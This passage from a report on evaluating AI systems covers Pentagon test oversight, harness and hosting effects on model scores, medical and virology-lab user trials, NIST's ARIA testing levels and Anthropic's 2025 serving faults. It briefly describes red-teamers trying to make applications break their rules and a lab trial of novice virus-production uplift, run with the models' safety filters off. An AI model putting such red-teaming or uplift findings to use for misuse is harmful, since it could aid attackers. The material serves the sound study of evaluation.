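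A poor result does not necessarily stop a programme either. DOT&E judged 30% of the 52 systems unsuitable, and the Pentagon cancelled none of them. In 2002, for example, a new version of the Patriot air-defence system did not meet all its key requirements in an operational test. The Army postponed full-rate production but kept buying missiles, two years' worth at a time. In Iraq in 2003 the system did well against simple ballistic missiles, as the test had predicted, but it also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Army later changed the software to address problems from both the test and the war.

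### Does testing cause the delays?

Programme managers have long complained that testing holds them up. DOT&E's 2014 study was a reply to that complaint. It covered programmes that had slipped by at least six months and had a full-rate production decision after 2000, and it recorded every reason that contributed to each delay:

| Reason | Programmes affected, out of 115 |
|---|---|
| Performance problems found in testing | 87 |
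| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 |
| Problems in conducting the test itself | 26 |

All 26 programmes that had trouble conducting a test also had at least one other reason for delay. Sixteen of them were Navy programmes, and testing itself often delayed these because they had to wait for ships or targets. An operational test at sea requires real crews on fleet ships and targets that behave like the enemy's weapons, and these are scarce.

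The office had a stake in the result. Inside Defense, a trade publication, noted that the study could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. The method also leaves room for doubt because the study counts how many programmes each reason affected, not how many months each one added. It also measures delay against a schedule, so time originally scheduled for testing doesn't count. However, an outside review, GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), similarly concluded that the office's oversight had led to few significant disputes and limited increases in cost and schedule.

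Critics could accept all these numbers and still blame testing for the months engineers spend fixing flaws that would never have mattered in combat. When a flaw would have killed a crew, the delay is due to the flaw rather than the test. The study does not sort its 87 programmes this way. Doing so would require judging each flaw, and testers and programme managers might disagree.

### The 2024 guidance on integrating AI

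The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO, has adapted this tradition to AI. Its 2024 guidance divides testing into four areas: the model, systems integration, human integration and operational use. Model testing corresponds roughly to a capability evaluation, and operational testing asks about effectiveness, suitability and survivability as it does for any weapon. Systems integration is the area that matters most for a model on a new platform. CDAO lists five things to test there, which for the lighter bridge drone might mean the following:

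| Property | Question about the drone |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Can the model, the new camera and the flight controller together carry out an inspection? |
| Reliability | Do they still manage it on the 200th flight, when parts are worn and the lens is dirty? |
| Security | Can an outsider change the images or commands that pass between the parts? |
| Compatibility | Can the parts share one small computer, and do they agree on what a pixel means? |
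| Interoperability | Does the repair database attach each image to the correct part of the bridge? |

The guidance advises integrating step by step. The bridge firm might first feed the model recorded images from the new camera, then connect the live camera on a bench, then connect the flight controller with the propellers removed, and only then fly. This makes faults easier to trace. If the firm connects ten parts at once and something goes wrong, up to 45 interfaces could be responsible. If nine parts already work together and a problem appears when the tenth is added, the engineers can start with the new interfaces, of which there are at most nine. They can't check only those, because a new part may expose an existing fault elsewhere. The early steps make the final test easier to interpret but do not replace it, because some hazards appear only when the finished drone is in moving air.

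Two of the guidance's examples, a dirty lens and lighter hardware that breaks an unstated assumption, apply directly to a model that moves. The second is almost exactly the bridge firm's situation. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, explains why such changes are hard to notice. Dirt builds up slowly, so performance declines gradually, and even an update to a sensor's software can alter the data that reaches the model. Current methods do not reliably recognise inputs unlike the training data, so the model can't be relied on to flag the problem. For example, a model with no training images from freezing weather will still give an answer in freezing weather.

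Like integration readiness levels, CDAO's list still relies on an engineer to realise that focal length matters, although a separate heading for compatibility makes this more likely. CDAO described its frameworks as a first step and said more detailed guidebooks would follow. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testers, has a section on the frameworks.

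### Rules for AI in weapons

The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets requirements for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It tells testers to focus on the AI model as part of the complete system, because models often depend on the surrounding system in ways that are hard to anticipate.

Several of its requirements would help with a change of platform. Testers must consider the effects of compressing or converting a model to run on different hardware. They must keep an independent test set that the developer never sees, that shares no items with the developer's data, and that includes conditions absent from the training data. The test strategy must also name the measurements that testers will repeat when a system gains new sensors or data feeds, so the bridge firm would have to repeat those measurements if it changed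 its camera.

The manual also requires testers to find out how well users can predict what the system will do, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. After fielding, testers must support safeguards such as alerts and a way to return to an earlier version of the software. Test organisations must decide when a significant change calls for another readiness review.

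However, the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. Swift, the drone that beat human racing champions, learned to fly by reinforcement learning, so the manual would not cover a military version of its controller. It also would not cover the language models that the Pentagon now wants to use throughout the department.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in January 2023, covers weapons that select or attack targets with some autonomy. The National Academies quote it as requiring DOT&E to evaluate whether such weapons have met rigorous test standards in realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do, so that failures are unlikely and their consequences limited. This duty covers only weapons on the office's oversight list. In 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, which sets rules on AI for UK forces.

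### Cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered an immediate reorganisation of DOT&E. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the order cut the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

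GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit of the change, gives figures that allow a rough estimate of the workload:

| | Before the order | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian positions | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 | 173 |
| Programmes per position | 3.0 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

The number of programmes per position fell after June 2025 because the office regained 15 positions. By January 2026 each position still covered about 30% more programmes than before the order, even though the office had dropped 92 programmes from its list. With the old list, the 45 positions would each have covered 5.9 programmes, nearly twice as many as before the order. GAO found that several factors led to the shorter list, so the cuts do not fully explain it. The ratios are approximate because the list figures are for fiscal years 2024 and 2025.

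The office's staff told GAO that they had received more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A halt to a support contract also cut off their access to test data for about two months. GAO credits the reorganisation with streamlining some processes. The most serious warning in its audit, that troops may receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings, comes from the staff. They know the work best, but they also have reason to oppose the cuts, and it is too early for field results to confirm or refute the warning.

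In an August 2026 letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of Congress demanded a reversal of the cuts. They put the earlier civilian staff at 126, well above the other counts, and complained that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Some of the reliability figures above come from those reports, so without them outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the cuts have led to worse weapons.

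The letter also raises a problem with faster procurement routes. The "middle tier" of acquisition lets the armed services prototype and field equipment quickly, but by February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on DOT&E's list. DOT&E staff worry that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of such programmes.

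These cuts have a precedent. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, told a National Research Council workshop that weapons' reliability problems had become very serious in the mid-1990s. Reforms in that period abolished military standards, reduced oversight from the top and severely cut staff. The share of operational tests in which large systems met their reliability requirement fell from 41% in 1985–1990 to 20% in 1996–2000. Weapons were also becoming more complex, so the reforms may explain only part of the decline. The reforms also cut engineering staff, whereas the 2025 order cut an office that checks other people's work. The National Research Council quotes a Pentagon advisory board's warning that no amount of testing can make up for poor reliability planning at the start. A smaller test office might therefore have little effect on the quality of weapons and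 mainly reduce what anyone knows about it.

### The 30-day target

On 9 January 2026, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to get the latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and to make this a main criterion in choosing suppliers. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting, hiring and security approvals. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute.

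The board cannot cancel the operational tests that the law requires for major weapons. But much of what makes a test of AI informative, such as independent data and repeat tests after a sensor change, appears in the department's own documents, such as the 2024 manual, and not in the law. The strategy does not revoke the manual or Directive 3000.09 by name, but it orders CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy.

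The strategy also launched seven projects to set the pace for the rest of the department. One will give three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial models. Another, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for planning and managing battles, including the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Users were to demonstrate early results within six months, by 9 July. According to one commentary on the defence site War on the Rocks, the department missed the deadline and has made no statement about the projects' status. This leaves outsiders without the evidence the strategy promised, but it doesn't show that the technology failed, since the department may have held demonstrations it hasn't disclosed.

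On 5 June, a presidential memorandum had repeated the one-month target and called for removing unnecessary barriers to deployment. It also made assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, and ordered standard testing methods and a reserve of outside experts. According to War on the Rocks, it did not name an office to provide the assurance or fund the work.

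### The case for speed

Hegseth mainly argues that delay also harms people. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he said that barriers in testing and contracting are "now treated as operational risks". Troops may die if an opponent adopts a useful system a year before they do, and test reports will not record those deaths. In GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the barrier board, claims that speed "defines victory in the AI era".

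The argument is stronger when it is based on how quickly developers release new models. War on the Rocks reports that the security approval a system needs to join a government network can take 12 to 18 months. If a developer releases a new model every three months, it will have released four to six newer ones by the time troops can use the approved model. The newer models may well make fewer mistakes, so a slow process can keep a less safe model in use. A procedure that tests a system once and then leaves it alone for ten years does not suit a product that changes this quickly.

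Supporters can also argue that use is itself a test. The strategy calls for giving AI to operators, collecting their feedback within days and improving it quickly. Operational testers value real users and realistic conditions for the same reason. Even War on the Rocks, which is critical of the strategy, calls the removal of some of the barriers long overdue. In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies often failed to follow good practice, such as involving testers early.

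### The case against it

GAO's criticism, however, supports testing earlier and more often, which is harder with a smaller staff. DOT&E's study of delays further weakens the case for speed. If delays come mostly from flaws that tests reveal, skipping the tests speeds up delivery but leaves troops to find the flaws. Late repairs can also be expensive. After seven years of producing the F-22A fighter, the Air Force had to budget another $400 million to fix quality problems and meet the aircraft's basic reliability requirements.

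Putting a new model in an old system can create the same kind of hazard as putting an old model on a new drone. Suppose a targeting assistant outputs "unknown" when it can't identify a vehicle, and the software around it sends every such case to a human analyst. A newer model identifies more vehicles correctly but outputs "cannot confirm" when it is unsure. The software has no rule for that phrase, so it leaves the vehicle on the target list. The system has become more dangerous, even though the new model scores better and the software works as specified. Replacing models every few months would create many opportunities for such mismatches.

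Thirty days are also too few to rule out rare failures. A team that ran ten realistic trials a day for a month would complete 300, and if none failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1%. War on the Rocks reports that US forces used Claude, through the Maven targeting software, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign. At a 1% failure rate, about ten of those targets would be wrong. Testing for the whole month would also leave no time to fix any problems the team found. In the most recent public figures, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

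User feedback cannot fill this gap without a way to find out when the system was wrong. Operators can report a crash or a slow answer, but they are much less likely to report a confident, well-written identification of the wrong vehicle, because they may never learn it was wrong. The strategy measures success by how much people use a system and how it affects their missions, but usage can rise because people trust a system too much. War on the Rocks also warns of the opposite, that operators will avoid a model if nobody can tell them when it fails, in which case rapid deployment would not lead to rapid adoption.

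A compromise is possible because much of the testing can be automated. The bridge firm could rerun a fixed set of trials overnight on every new model, using the real camera and flight controller. The Pentagon's targeting software could have similar trials, including cases where the right answer is "unknown". These would catch the mismatches engineers had anticipated. The longer tests with troops could be reserved for large changes and for uses that can kill. The Department of Defense manual already tells testers to automate as much as they can and to support reverting to earlier versions when problems appear.

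The 30-day target applies both to a model that drafts supply requests in an office and to one that helps choose military targets. A month may be more than enough for the office model, because a clerk can correct its errors the next morning.

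## Experiments that keep the model and change its surroundings

A field test exposes a system to new users, equipment and conditions all at once, so a bad result rarely shows which change caused it. Experimenters can find out by keeping the model and changing one thing around it. The bridge firm, for example, could fly its old drone with the old lens and then the new one, and attribute any clear difference in failures to the lens. Researchers have run similar experiments with language models, changing the software around them, the company hosting them or the people using them. Some changes lowered performance sharply and others raised it, so a system can perform better or worse in deployment than its capability score suggests.

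### Two harnesses for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. People can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a September 2026 test in which GPT-6 Astra played with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for the model. The scores below are for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

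| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best score for each harness. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points (max) to 80 points (low). Going from low to max effort adds 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one point with the other. The max-effort run also cost less with the better harness, at about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

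OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how a harness can matter this much, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest parts. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older history instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

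OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra found a gap in the same direction. Astra gained 36 points at max effort and Sol gained 25. The two tests used different sets of games, so the gains aren't precisely comparable, but they give no reason to expect stronger models to depend less on their harness.

Which score a buyer should use depends on what the buyer will deploy. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both retain reasoning and condense long histories, so the higher score is more relevant to someone who will use Astra through them. A company that writes its own minimal software around the model may get a result closer to the lower score. Comparing scores from different harnesses is a common mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness,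 not the model* says that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The difference between those scores is 92 points, but it is 55 when both models use the Standard harness.

An evaluator who tried only the Standard harness at low effort would have recorded 17.5% on games that Astra can play almost perfectly, so an inability argument based on such a test could be badly wrong. These games have fixed rules and no one who could be harmed, so the scores don't show whether the better harness makes Astra more dangerous.

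### The same weights on different servers

Meta and some other developers publish their models' trained parameters, or weights. Hosting companies then run the models and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. The customer can't see whether the host has reduced the weights' precision or implemented a setting incorrectly.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way to check from outside. It works as follows:

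1. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a reference copy of the model, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each.
2. For every pair of answers to a prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same character.
3. The distance between host and reference is the average match within the reference answers, plus the average match within the host's answers, minus twice the average match between the two sets. If the averages were 20, 22 and 15, for instance, the distance would be 20 + 22 − 30 = 12.
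4. The tester works out how large a distance two samples from the same source would show by chance, and flags the host if the observed distance is larger.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial services that nine companies had built on four of Meta's Llama models. The test flagged 11 as differing from Meta's weights, even though the researchers had accepted two levels of numerical precision as faithful. Chance alone would have flagged fewer than one on average. Some of the other 20 may also have differed, since the test missed a fair share of deliberate alterations in simulations. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that would affect the output. Perplexity's version of a small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did.

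One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, a host whose services passed every test. The researchers disclose this in the paper and say that none of the hosts saw the results before publication.

A flagged service differs from the original model but may not be worse. On a set of programming tasks, the measured distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed. Perplexity's answers appeared less varied than the original model's, which some customers might prefer. Whether these comparisons keep the model fixed is also debatable, because a host that rounds the weights has arguably altered the model, although customers still buy it under the same name.

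A test of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, separates the effects of the model and its surroundings more cleanly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running the published weights on vLLM, a free program for serving models. The test consisted of about 4,000 requests, many of which required a tool call (a structured instruction to another program, such as a search engine). The model made 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service and 218 on vLLM.

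The engineer traced the loss to three mismatches:

- Kimi's prompts must end with a marker that opens the model's turn. The setting that adds this marker was not among those the model's files explicitly declared, and vLLM discards undeclared settings for security reasons. Without the marker, the model often carried on the conversation as plain text instead of replying.
- vLLM turned empty messages into lists. Kimi's formatting template expected text, so it copied the list's programming notation into the prompt.
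- vLLM rejected valid tool calls if their labels deviated from Kimi's official format. The model sometimes imitated non-standard labels from earlier in a conversation. Moonshot's service corrects such labels before the model reads them.

At least the first two are integration hazards, because each part did what its designers intended. Dropping undeclared settings was a deliberate precaution, and the template handled the kind of message it was written for. No test on Moonshot's service could have revealed either problem.

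After both teams made changes, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007), but 318 of 1,325 attempted calls, or 24%, still failed validation. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that were not listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component that restricts the model's output to the listed tools, but vLLM had no such component at the time. The absence of invalid calls on Moonshot's service was therefore partly due to a safeguard that doesn't come with the weights. A company could download the model because of that record and then run it without the safeguard. These counts also measure only whether calls were well formed, not whether they were the right calls to make.

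Moonshot has since published a set of checks for hosts. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports "widespread" differences between Moonshot's service and other companies', and attributes many early complaints to incorrect sampling settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words. Each check targets a particular kind of fault. For example, long mathematics problems expose memory errors and loss of precision that short questions don't reveal. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot sells access to Kimi and gains if customers distrust its competitors, but it has made five of the six checks public, so other hosts can dispute its results.

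A newer audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), applied the test by Gao and colleagues to three unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. The test flagged one reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on both mathematics and science questions. These sellers may have substituted another model, so the result can't measure the effect of a platform. A buyer who compares two hosts first needs to confirm that both are serving the same model.

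### Medical advice for the public

Changing the user can matter as much as changing the software. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led trial published in February 2026 by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested whether language models help people decide what to do about medical symptoms. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten written scenarios each, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

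The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
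| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. That ratio implies that the control group named a relevant condition in at most about 48% of cases, half the rate the models achieved alone.

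The middle row of the table helps to locate the losses. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases alone but in only 69% of their conversations, a loss of about 26 points before participants gave their answers. One reason was missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message left out part of what the model needed. At least 34 more points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 39% were correct, so they were barely better at selecting from the suggestions than someone choosing at random.

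The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers also tried two cheaper tests to see whether they could have predicted this. First, they selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while the people using it scored below 20%. Second, they replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming relevant conditions in 61% of conversations, and their results varied far less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and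 scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

Simulated patients' scores were a poor guide to which scenarios real participants found hard. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real participants scored only about two to three points higher on the course of action, and the estimates were imprecise. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores.

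The comparison between people who used the models and the control group is strong because participants were assigned at random. The comparison with the models alone is harder to interpret. When tested alone, the models received a complete description prepared by doctors, while participants had to decide which details to pass on. Part of the gap therefore comes from differences in the input, but real patients don't arrive with a doctor's summary either. A chatbot that interviewed people systematically, as a doctor does, might narrow the gap without any change to the model.

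The trial took place between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. Newer models would surely score higher when tested alone, but the researchers consider it unclear whether the people using them would benefit. The participants also weren't ill, so the trial measured their judgement rather than harm. Its accuracy scores count an unnecessary ambulance and an untreated haemorrhage as equal errors, although the second can kill. The trial did find, however, that all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

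### Novices in a biology laboratory

The same kind of shortfall can be good news if the task is dangerous. Language models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory biology, which has raised fears that they could help an untrained person make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the rest could use only the internet.

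The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to the models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the models' effect on this outcome is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

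Other measures suggest a modest benefit. Among participants with the models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, the easiest core task, compared with 55% of those without. The group with the models also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that access to a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

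Participants' records suggest some reasons why high test scores didn't lead to finished experiments. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that novices would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

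Unlike the harness comparison, the trial does not keep a single model fixed. It randomly assigned participants to work with or without access to models, so the gap between written tests and laboratory work comes from comparing the trial with separate benchmarks. Participants with access could use the three companies' latest models throughout, including new ones that OpenAI and Anthropic released during the trial.

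Little help from a model was a failing in the medical trial, but here it is reassuring, because a model that gives novices little help with a virus is a smaller threat than its test scores suggest. The laboratory was also fully equipped and the researchers had turned off the models' safety filters, both of which would make success easier than it would be at home with a public product. The reassurance is limited, however, because 40 per cent of the participants with access to the models never uploaded an image, and a more skilled user might have got more out of them. All the models also date from August 2025 or earlier, and developers have released several generations since.

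### ARIA's three levels of testing

Each experiment so far compared only one or two changes. The US standards institute, NIST, has tried to combine several in one procedure. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme tests the same application at three levels. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing confirms claimed capabilities, red teaming stress-tests the application, and field testing examines how people engage with it in regular use.

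*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The three tasks were discussing a television series without revealing the plot, planning meals around a person's diet, and planning a trip. In model testing, the application received a fixed script of prompts. Red-teamers tried to make it break its rules, for example by getting it to recommend driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers planned a meal or trip of their own and stopped when they had the information they wanted.

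Annotators then rated the conversations, and the red-teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) converted the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk that the application is not valid and reliable. It published these examples:

| Level and source of rating | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
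| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, since each is a different application with a different task. Within their own columns, the trip planner and television guide had the fewest problems when they answered scripted prompts, and annotators found more once people were involved. The meal planner did worst on scripted prompts, perhaps because ordinary users asked for easier meals. One of its eight scripted prompts asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", and others covered a vegetarian, a budget, a nut allergy and a patient with coeliac disease.

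In field testing, users of the trip planner and meal planner reported less risk than annotators did, while users of the television guide reported more. The planners' users may have reported less risk because they can't spot some errors. For example, a traveller may not discover that a bus route is wrong until the day of the trip.

In all three examples, the application's overall score is the highest of its scores on the three levels, so a good result with scripted prompts can't offset a bad one in the field. If NIST had used model testing alone, the trip planner would have scored 0.72 instead of 2.88.

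The cause of the differences between levels is less clear, because the levels change the prompts as well as the people. The scores were also published without margins of error, which NIST is still developing, so a gap as small as that between 3.52 and 3.06 may be noise. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* adds that the programme does not certify products, and that agencies and industries can adapt later rounds to the risks they are willing to accept.

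NIST chose harmless tasks to represent serious ones. For instance, plot spoilers stand in for private or dangerous information. This makes it possible to test with members of the public, but NIST didn't check in the pilot whether an application that reveals the end of a television series would also reveal medical records. It also didn't measure harm directly. Participants reported how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but NIST didn't track whether anyone with a nut allergy became ill.

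## Observed failures of AI systems that had passed evaluation

Companies and hospitals have deployed AI products after evaluating them, then discovered faults that the evaluations had missed. Some faults came from parts that worked badly together, which a more realistic test would expose. Others were missed because the tests measured the wrong thing, and a more realistic test might still miss them.

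### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the infrastructure around its Claude models that made answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs the models on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

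On 5 August, routing software began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were set up for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across servers unintentionally increased the number of misrouted requests. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

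The routing was also "sticky", so later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 20 requests would have about a 15% chance of at least one bad answer. Sticky routing concentrates the same number of bad answers on fewer people, which helps to explain why users' reports contradicted one another.

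The risk depended on where a customer bought access, as it did in the controlled comparisons of hosting companies. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. An evaluator testing through Google's cloud would have had to send at least 250,000 requests to expect one to be misrouted.

A separate fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

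The remaining fault dated back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token during text generation. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks one at random from the more likely ones. The model calculated these probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) had converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. For example, if two tokens had probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4004, a 32-bit calculation would rank the first higher, while the 16-bit format would round both to about 0.4004 and make them tie. Different steps could therefore rank different tokens highest, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped.

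Anthropic added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and, believing it had fixed the cause, deleted the workaround. This exposed another bug that the workaround had been hiding, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly two other models. Whether it appeared also depended on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

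Of these problems, the precision mismatch is the clearest integration hazard. The compiler's conversion to 32 bits was expected behaviour and the model's 16-bit format was a deliberate choice, but together they could discard the best token. The misconfigured servers and the faulty approximation are better described as component faults. The routing error also began as a component fault, but an ordinary change elsewhere made it up to twenty times as common.

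### Why the evaluations missed them

Before releasing a change widely, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and gave the change to a small group of users. Anthropic says the evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a programming agent may write a broken line, notice the error message, and fix the line. It still passes the task, so its score doesn't reflect the mistake the user saw.

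Averages also hide such faults. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of a benchmark's tasks, and misrouting lowers its chance of success by 20 percentage points. If misrouting affects 0.8% of tasks, the score falls by 0.16 points. At 16%, the rate in the fault's worst hour, the score falls by 3.2 points. Two runs of 1,000 independent tasks can easily differ by 3.5 points by chance, so an evaluator could miss the fault even at that rate.

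The investigation was slow for other reasons too. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the bad answers harder to reproduce. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's routing change.

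Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, and that it would run evaluations continuously on the live service. Live testing matters because a test sent directly to a correctly configured server can't detect that the router is choosing the wrong one. This remedy would be harder for the bridge firm to copy, because a fault that appears only during live use is much less tolerable in a drone above a road than in a chatbot, where it results in a poor answer.

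### Claude Code in 2026

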